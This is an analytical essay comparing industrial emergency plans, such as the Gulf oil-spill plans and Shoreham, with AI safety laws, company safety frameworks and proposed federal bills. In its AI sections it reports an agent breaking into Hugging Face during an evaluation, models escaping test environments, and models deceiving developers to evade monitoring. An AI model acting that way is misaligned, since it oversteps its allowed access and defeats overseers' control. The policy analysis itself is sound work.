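Five oil companies had formally separate but nearly identical plans for spills in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, a well BP was drilling blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven workers and spilling oil into the Gulf for 87 days. That June, members of Congress questioned the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and the American arms of BP and Shell about their plans, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013).

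Each plan was more than 500 pages long, and the same contractor, The Response Group, had written all five. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said that 90 per cent of the content was identical. Four plans mentioned protecting walruses, which he said had not lived in the Gulf for 3 million years. Three listed a phone number for an expert who had died in 2005, four years before at least one of the plans was filed. ExxonMobil's plan had a 40-page appendix on dealing with the media, including 13 press releases drafted in advance, but only nine pages on removing oil.

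ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, admitted that the walruses were an embarrassment but defended the similarity. He said that regulations prescribed much of the content and that the companies shared boats, booms and skimming equipment, so their plans relied on the same resources. He thought there should be one unified plan. ExxonMobil prepared a plan for each well in addition to its regional one.

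Tillerson's argument for sharing was reasonable, since five separate fleets would sit idle most of the time. A Coast Guard review later found that the national response system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 oil spills a year. But a shared stock has to be large enough for the accident. All five companies relied on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into droplets, stored at Kiln, Mississippi. At a typical dose of one gallon for every 20 gallons of oil, that stock would treat about 10,500 barrels. The well was then releasing up to 40,000 barrels a day by the estimate used at the hearing, so the stock would have treated about six hours of flow. Responders eventually used about 1.8 million gallons of dispersant.

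The more serious fault was that companies promised more in their plans than they could deliver. BP said in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, six times the estimated flow it was failing to contain. Tillerson explained that regulators required companies to calculate a worst case by prescribed methods, and that a permit did not guarantee oil would stay off the shore. Under questioning, he conceded that when such spills happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them."

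Correcting the wildlife section and the telephone numbers would have made the plans look better, but it would not have helped anyone stop the blowout. According to the presidential commission's staff, quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), BP had no available and tested way to stop a deepwater blowout other than drilling a relief well, which takes months. The Minerals Management Service, which had approved the plans, had at most five employees in Houston to oversee BP's efforts.

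Oil companies also shared much of the remedy. In July 2010 the four other companies announced a joint system for capping deepwater wells and collecting the oil. Later that year the government told operators to show they had access to such equipment. One capping device can serve many companies, but engineers still have to check whether it fits a particular well and whether that well would hold the pressure once closed.

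### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke had already called plans like these "fantasy documents". After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, he went to Alaska to study the response. In the library at Valdez, the port where the oil pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He used the phrase while telling a former oil worker about the spill plans he had been reading, as he recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press).

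The oil industry in Alaska had claimed that it could respond to a spill of 200,000 barrels. In one breakdown that Clarke quotes, for 4,000 barrels, weathering and evaporation would remove 400, skimmers would collect 1,000 and another 1,000 would disperse. Crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. The industry expected to recover 2,500 barrels in all, or 62.5 per cent. Clarke would have counted 20 per cent as a success, and said that nobody had ever recovered that much on open water.

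He traced the error to planners applying assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where a clean-up can succeed, to a huge spill. In 2010 he suspected that companies in the Gulf had similarly assumed that shallow-water methods would work in deep water, but said he did not yet have definitive details. Later estimates by government scientists support his doubts about the planned methods. The scientists put recovery by skimmers at only about 3 per cent of the oil and removal by burning at about 5 per cent. Equipment at the wellhead, much of it improvised during the emergency, captured about 17 per cent.

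Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* that such plans have no chance of succeeding but serve companies and the public as symbols of control, order and stability. One example is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would take over if managers died. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

Clarke also found that electricity companies based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked in natural disasters, according to Guillén's (2001) review of the book. Clarke and Quarantelli agree more than this finding suggests. Quarantelli favoured general planning, but he also warned against treating a disaster as a big accident and said catastrophes needed somewhat different planning. Copying a plan from a smaller event can be more dangerous than copying one from a different hazard. A warning system that works for a flood may well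 work for a gas leak that threatens the same number of people at the same speed, but a method that works for 100 barrels of oil may be useless for 100,000.

An emergency plan reassures people without enabling a response when it relies mainly on something nobody has shown to work at the necessary size and speed, and whoever approves the plan does not ask for proof. Copying makes this more likely, because an unproven measure looks like standard practice once several companies have included it in their plans. But a largely copied plan can still work, as many plans for small harbour spills probably do.

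A plan written for a single site can also fail the test. The plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, could not have been used anywhere else. Suffolk County had concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part, so the electricity company planned to have its own employees direct traffic. Clarke and Perrow use Shoreham to argue that organisations justify complex systems to themselves and others with plans that rest on little or no experience.

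It is less clear whether fantasy documents do damage or merely fail to help. Guillén complains that Clarke wavers on this, though he suspects that they make organisations less vigilant. At the 2010 hearing, Markey said that the five companies had spent $39 billion on exploration in three years but an average of only $20 million a year on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response. Overconfidence in their plans could explain the gap, but so could the federal law that then generally limited an offshore operator's liability for spill damages to $75 million, not counting clean-up costs.

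### Working relationships

People who write an unrealistic plan together may still learn whom to call. Peter Denning of the US Naval Postgraduate School studied disasters such as the 2004 tsunami and Hurricane Katrina. According to a summary in the management journal Reflections (2018), he found that the quality of the response depended on the network of people that came together to provide relief, not on planning or equipment. If he is right, a county could gain from writing an evacuation plan even if its evacuation times were wrong, because the police chief and the hospital director would have met.

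This argument supports the planning meetings more than the written plan. A company that buys a finished plan from a contractor may never hold those meetings. Good relationships also have limits, since even responders who worked well together could not have capped BP's well without a suitable device.

BP's American president, Lamar McKay, told Congress that the spill plans had been the foundation of the response and that the response's command structure was working. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but by mid-July the response had grown to about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels. However, the command structure came from the government's national contingency plan, which covered every company, so BP would have had it without writing 500 pages of its own.

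### Preliminary plans for reactors

In the United States, the preliminary emergency plans that companies submit when they apply to build a nuclear reactor also often contain little. The NRC reviewed these plans for its July 2026 proposal to drop them and found that they were "often nothing more than a general structure and placeholder". Many of the details depend on the finished plant and on agreements with local responders, which a company often does not have when it applies.

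Under the proposal, applicants for an early site permit could still submit the main features of a plan if they had the details. The agency also encourages companies to discuss emergency planning with its staff before they apply.

Requiring better preliminary plans would probably not have helped. A company can't truthfully name the night-shift staff of a plant it has not built, and if the NRC insisted on more detail, applicants would have to invent or copy it. An honest placeholder at least contains no promise like BP's 250,000 barrels a day.

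But some questions can be answered before construction, and the answers can decide whether a site is usable. Shoreham's owner had spent more than $5 billion by the time the plant was ready to run, and the plant never operated commercially. Long Island's shape and its few roads to the mainland were already known when construction began in the 1970s. Planners could have asked how people would leave, and whether the county would help, without first designing an emergency control room.

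The NRC could replace the preliminary plan with a few questions of this kind. Its siting rules already require applicants to identify physical features of a site that could seriously impede emergency planning. It could also require a signed statement from each local authority describing the help that authority expects to provide. The resulting document would be a few pages long and hard to copy, though a local authority might change its mind before the reactor opened. Voluntary discussions are a weaker substitute, because a company with a difficult site has the most reason to put them off.

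### Ways to detect a copied plan

Software can compare two plans in seconds and would have found the overlap between the Gulf plans. Reviewers would still need to judge whether the overlap matters, since identical radio instructions are harmless but identical lists of threatened wildlife in Alaska and Louisiana are not. A regulator could mark the passages that ought to differ between sites and compare only those.

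An inspector can also telephone the people named in a plan and ask to see the equipment. If a plan lists 200 contacts and ten are out of date, an inspector who calls 20 at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one outdated entry. This check takes little effort to find neglect, and it would probably have revealed that the expert was dead. But a plan with correct telephone numbers can still have too few boats, so the inspector should also ask how much oil the boats have collected in rough water and how long they take to arrive.

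Site-specific questions test whether the operator's staff understand their own plan. At the chlorine plant, an inspector might ask the night supervisor which homes the gas would reach first in a west wind, and what the drivers would do if the bridge were closed. A supervisor who has only a contractor's document will struggle to answer. Inspectors must know the area well enough to recognise a wrong answer. The questions also don't test equipment, so a supervisor who answers perfectly may still lack a working siren.

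Unannounced exercises show whether people answer the telephone and equipment arrives when nobody has had time to prepare. American regulators can order them under the national programme for oil-spill exercises, but they generally last no more than about four hours and involve a small spill. An operator could therefore pass one without being able to stop a deepwater blowout, and regulators would need to test the equipment for a worst-case spill separately. Regulators also can't hold an unannounced evacuation of a town, because the exercise itself could injure people.

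Regulators can put surprises into an announced exercise instead. At Shoreham in February 1986, evaluators sent messages reporting that a gravel truck and a fuel truck had blocked evacuation routes, and the company's response organisation reacted slowly. In 1988 an NRC licensing board found fundamental flaws in the plan. The company held another exercise that year, and FEMA accepted the result. The NRC granted a full-power licence in 1989, although New York State had already arranged to close the plant. The exercises identified faults the company could work on, but neither tested whether Long Island's residents could evacuate.

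Officials can also identify the right problem in an exercise and still fail to solve it. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through an imaginary hurricane called Pam, which flooded New Orleans and stranded residents who had no transport. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

Evidence from larger numbers of exercises is encouraging but indirect. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies from the health sector and found that exercises generally improved participants' knowledge and confidence and revealed gaps in plans. It found much less evidence that exercises improved responses to real emergencies, which are too rare and varied to compare easily.

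Reports written after an exercise or a disaster can become fantasy documents too. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often produce lists of lessons to prove that somebody has done something. A regulator can guard against this by repeating the part of an exercise that went wrong, with different staff and without saying beforehand which part it will repeat.

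The NRC's 2026 proposal would loosen some checks on nuclear emergency plans. Operators would no longer need a review of the whole emergency programme by people who are not responsible for running it. The NRC considers these reviews redundant because it inspects the programmes itself. It would keep an annual review of how well operators work with state and local governments.

Before loading fuel, a new plant would still have to complete an exercise that tests both the staff and the written plan. The exercise would no longer have to take place within two years of starting up, so a delayed project would not have to repeat it, though after a five-year delay many of the people who took part might have left. A new reactor beside an existing one could share that plant's exercise if their plans were similar. Both reactors rely on the same county sirens and buses, so one test of them may be enough.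 But the new reactor's control-room staff would need their own test if its accidents would look different on their instruments.

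## What AI laws and company safety frameworks require today

Governments have so far regulated the most capable AI models mainly by making their developers write safety plans. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, and the European Union has a code of practice. The main document is a safety framework, which explains publicly how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Lawmakers have specified which companies must write one, which subjects it must cover and how quickly a company must report an accident. Each company still decides how dangerous a model may become before it adds safeguards or withholds the model.

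### Three state laws from one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but companies have until 2028 to publish the framework it requires.

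Much of the wording in the three laws is identical. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

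The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The company must also explain how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

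SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company might comply with the item on outside assessors in the bill's list by writing that it seldom uses any. SB 53 is therefore a management-based requirement, under which every large developer has the same duty but writes its own plan. New York's law requires slightly more, since a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, but neither law lets the state demand a particular test.

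### Training compute and revenue

The three state laws apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would take about 290 days to reach this total and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour.

The laws then divide these developers into two classes by revenue. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write a framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer below the threshold publishes only a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Both classes must report serious incidents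 and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

These requirements are graded, but a company's revenue mainly shows what it can afford, while the thresholds for chemical plants track potential harm. Twenty tonnes of a toxic gas can do more harm than five. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York first defined large developers by computing power and switched to revenue in its amendments. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and enough money from investors could now train a model as capable as any of its rivals' without being required to have a framework in any of the three states.

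California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and fixed costs do burden small firms more. But this is a weak reason to excuse a company that can spend $140 million on one training run. Each law also requires frontier developers below the revenue threshold to report incidents, but only those above it face civil penalties for failing to do so.

Compute is closer to a measure of hazard, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, but the relation changes as methods improve. Suppose developers need half as much computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. If a model takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train this year, an equally capable one would take 0.8 × 10^26 next year, and none of the three laws would cover it. To address this, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting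 by January 2027, whether to change the definitions, though the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

The reporting deadlines are strictly uniform requirements because a start-up and a large company have the same time to report, whatever their models do. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, a difference that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

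The reporting period also begins at different moments in different states. In New York and Illinois, it begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If engineers reach that point at noon on 1 March and confirm the incident on 8 March, the company must report by noon on 4 March in those two states. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 8 March and so has until 23 March.

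Developers in California report to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Illinois uses its emergency management agency and attorney general, and New York has chosen an office within the department that regulates banks and insurers. SB 53 requires the Californian office only to receive and review the reports and to publish an anonymised summary each year. It does not require the office to plan for an AI accident or developers to rehearse one with it, although an emergency agency should know how to organise help.

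A short reporting deadline achieves little if few events trigger it. Under the three laws, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

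In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An intrusion like this, with no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, would probably not have to be reported under any of the three laws. Regulators of chemical plants and reactors learn much of what they know from near misses, but the three laws' definitions of a reportable incident leave out most near misses involving AI.

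### Holding companies to their own promises

A large developer must by law follow the framework it publishes. Suppose company A promises that outside experts will test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, and company B promises to consider such tests where appropriate. If both release a model without these tests, company A has broken the law and company B probably has not. This gives companies a reason to prefer B's vaguer wording.

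A company may also weaken its framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. By contrast, an American nuclear operator must get the NRC to amend its licence before making an emergency plan less effective.

The penalties are modest. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeated violations. Bad publicity may worry a company more, but only if someone discovers the violation. SB 53 relies on employees to do so. It protects those responsible for managing risks when they report a danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has no whistleblower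 provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic check on whether they keep them. Only Illinois has addressed this, by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended.

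That is true of the company's procedures, but the Illinois auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so Company B could pass the audit every year. The audit covers the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law, which includes following its own framework.

### Company, model and deployment in European law

European rules distinguish more clearly between documents that describe a company, a model and a deployment. The European Commission published its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, while those that declined to sign, such as Meta, must show this in some other way.

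The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered in Europe but not in California. A company can argue that its model lacks systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as having it. Europe's graded rule can therefore be tailored to include or exempt individual models, while the state laws have no such provision.

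Each signatory writes one framework for the whole company, in which it defines tiers of risk, states what level it will accept, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. Before putting each model on the market, the company must also write a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what conditions this reasoning would no longer hold. This report is close to a safety case. The company sends both documents to the EU's AI Office, whereas the American frameworks are addressed to the public.

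The code is more specific than the state laws about what a company must examine. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has written itself. A company that breaches its duties under the Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

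The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and must be reported even if no one is hurt.

| Instrument | Same for every covered developer | Graded | Decided by the company |
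|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days; a short report with each new model | Framework and risk summaries above $500 million in revenue | Danger thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; a short report with each new model | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, but described in detail |
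| Illinois, SB 315 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a short report with each new model | As in New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | As in California |
| EU code, safety chapter | Four risks to assess; incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Applies to models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Risk tiers, acceptable risk and safeguards |

None of these documents describes how a particular customer uses a model. This gap is easy to miss because "deploy" means different things in American and European law. Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others, whereas under the AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If a developer sells a model to an electricity company, the developer has deployed it under the state laws, but the electricity company is the deployer under the AI Act.

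The AI Act's requirements depend on how an AI system is used. If a model answers a shop's customers, the Act requires little beyond telling people that they are dealing with a machine. If the same model served as a safety component in running the electricity supply, it would be part of a "high-risk" system. The grid operator would then have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system seemed dangerous, the operator would have to stop using it and inform the supplier.

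Every deployer of a high-risk system has these duties, and most of the detail comes from the supplier's instructions, which hundreds of customers may share. The Act's closest equivalent to a plan for one deployment is an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which public bodies and some private ones must write before first using certain systems. This assessment is not required for systems that help run critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid.

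The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as machinery. Until December 2027, the shop and the grid operator have much the same obligations under the Act if they use the same model.

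### Voluntary federal commitments

The federal government has relied on agreements with companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that the order did not require government approval but aimed at a similar result.

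In September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. They agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, set up an internal team to check these controls, and submit to outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines are the same for all six companies, but their standards may differ. The accord extends auditing to the leading developers a year before Illinois requires it, but a company can withdraw without breaking the law.

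### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for binding rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who decides what is safe enough and whether a company needs permission to release a model.

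| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests the model | Does release need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Mostly the company; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator, through its decisions on approval | Independent verification organisations | Yes |
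| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block release |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its first version in July, which set duties according to a developer's size. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have had the lightest duties, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official would have licensed the outside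 assessors, and that the commerce secretary could have suspended development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The July bill set different duties for different developers, but these were meant to be the same in every state, so it would have barred states from adding substantive duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. In November Trahan released an outline that reversed this. Broadband Breakfast reported that it would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, making the federal rules a minimum. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. None of the three proposals would now displace stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits under any of them.

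On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although on paper the June order made the government's access voluntary.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their plans for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

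Requiring approval and allowing a veto can lead to the same decisions when the regulator has enough staff and time, but they differ when it does not. Suppose the regulator can examine ten models a year and companies finish fifteen. Five models wait if release needs approval, but if the government has only a veto, those five may go on sale without a proper examination unless the law also makes companies wait for the tests. The NRC's commissioners faced a similar choice in 2019 over flood hazards, and left the agency to act against individual plants.

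Unusually, the SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and then keep to them. British nuclear regulators can similarly make an operator's own limits binding. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, by which time a company might have replaced its best model several times.

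A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give every covered company the same duty to keep the ability to slow or stop its system. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others would be covered only if it also earned its operator at least $500 million the year before. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. But the Hugging Face breach, which the sponsors had in mind, involved an unreleased model and began during a test.

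### How much company frameworks agree

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared passages from twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies share a basic method. A company names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Most also describe how the company protects its model weights and when it would hold back a release.

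The companies agree much less on what counts as dangerous. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI asked whether a model would give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. That depends on what people could do without the model, so each release can make the next one look less dangerous. For example, if a freely available model can already give novices a good deal of help, a new model with the same ability would add almost nothing by Meta's measure, though it would add a lot compared with OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

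SB 53 is closer to OpenAI on this point. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. The definition limits which risks a company may ignore, but the company still chooses the thresholds in its framework.

METR described the policies without grading them. Others have given grades, and the grades are low.

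The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control or other existential danger. The index covers more than safety frameworks, including present harms and how openly a company shares information, so a company with a weak plan can still receive a good overall grade.

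In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, said what level of capability would make it pause development, or described a systematic way to look for unforeseen dangers.

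Such a percentage depends on the criteria. An aviation engineer would expect a numerical risk limit, but a company that wrote "less than one chance in a million" for an AI catastrophe today would probably be inventing the number, much as oil companies overstated how much oil they could recover. Scores also may not match what companies do, since a company can ignore a high-scoring framework or take great care despite a low-scoring one. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) tried to allow for this in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, whose seven criteria include whether a company is likely to comply with its framework and whether outsiders can check. The low scores are still informative about the missing pause thresholds, since a company can name a capability at which it would stop without estimating any probability.

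### Experiment or self-set bar

The differences between frameworks can be read as a useful experiment. Nobody yet knows the best test for a dangerous capability, and a legislature that had written one into law in 2023 would probably have chosen the wrong one. If twelve companies try different methods in public, each can copy what works. Stelling and colleagues found some support for this. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best actual framework, so companies could still improve by copying one another's practices.

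The same figure shows that waiting for them to do so has limits. Nearly half the marks are for practices that no company has fully adopted, so companies cannot fully adopt them just by copying one another.

An experiment also needs results. Companies can learn within weeks whether a filter stops people from obtaining dangerous instructions, because many users try to get round it, but they can't learn this way whether their threshold for halting development is right. Five years without a catastrophe would not show which company's threshold was right, just as safe years provide little evidence about rules for reactors.

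On the other reading, companies set their own standards, and competition lowers them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirmed that the risk had changed and said so publicly. One argument for this is that one company's restraint protects few people if the same help is available elsewhere. But if several companies adopt such a clause, the least careful of them can loosen the requirements for all. SB 53 would not prevent this, since a company that used the clause would be following its own framework.

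Both readings can be right about different parts of a framework. Companies have little competitive reason to hide a better test for biological risks, and publishing it helps other companies adopt it. But competition gives them a strong reason to set a high limit on acceptable risk, because they earn the revenue from a release while the public bears most of the danger.

California's government has begun to move away from relying on company frameworks. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations calling for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards, and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also expand incident reporting and let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. They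 followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under such a baseline, company B could no longer comply just by promising to consider a test, though company A could still promise more than the state required.

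## Which parts of an AI deployment safety plan can be uniform

California's proposed baseline would apply to developers and their models. A chemical plant's safety plan also depends on its site, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of a site is for an AI system. Which requirements can be the same for everyone depends largely on what that equivalent is.

### What plays the part of the site

A planner can use a facility's site to identify who could get hurt, who would respond and which operator is responsible. With AI, these people and organizations may be in different places. One model may serve a shop and an electricity grid at once. Harm can also happen far from whoever runs the model, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can run copies that the developer cannot recall.

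Assessors could examine any of three things:

- **The company.** For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools.
- **The model.** Developers usually test a new model before release and publish the results.
- **The deployment.** This is the model together with its instructions, the systems it can reach and the people who supervise it.

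Whether part of a safety plan can be uniform depends on the risk it addresses. The risk that thieves steal the model's weights depends on the company's security. The model's underlying ability to explain how to make a nerve agent is the same in every deployment, although safeguards may block it from giving that information to users. Its ability to delete a hospital's records depends on the access the hospital gives it.

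*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons and treaties, which have little to do with safety plans. The more relevant works, on domestic safety regulation, recommend that developers set acceptable levels of risk in advance and show that they stay below them, that an expert public body oversee developers, and that everyone learn from reported incidents and near misses. One proposal adapts nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires it to carry insurance.

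The comparison is weaker where nuclear rules rely on physical things, such as fuel rods that inspectors can count, because software is easy to copy and hard to monitor. AI also changes faster than reactors, private companies have led its development from early on, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Some reviewed authors also note that releasing a model's weights has no close parallel in nuclear technology.

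Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because the failure is a reason not to copy a policy. For example, a radius works for an emergency planning zone because a radioactive plume thins out as it travels, but an AI agent can damage a computer on another continent as easily as one next door. For AI, the nearest equivalent to distance is access, meaning which systems the model can change and how quickly someone can cut it off.

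### The same model, alone and in a team

The risk can change even if the model and the task stay the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, using five Anthropic models. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500.

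The researchers chose goals that no program could meet at the same time. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. A program that kept to the cost limit could treat at most 14 patients, half the number with sepsis. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over savings.

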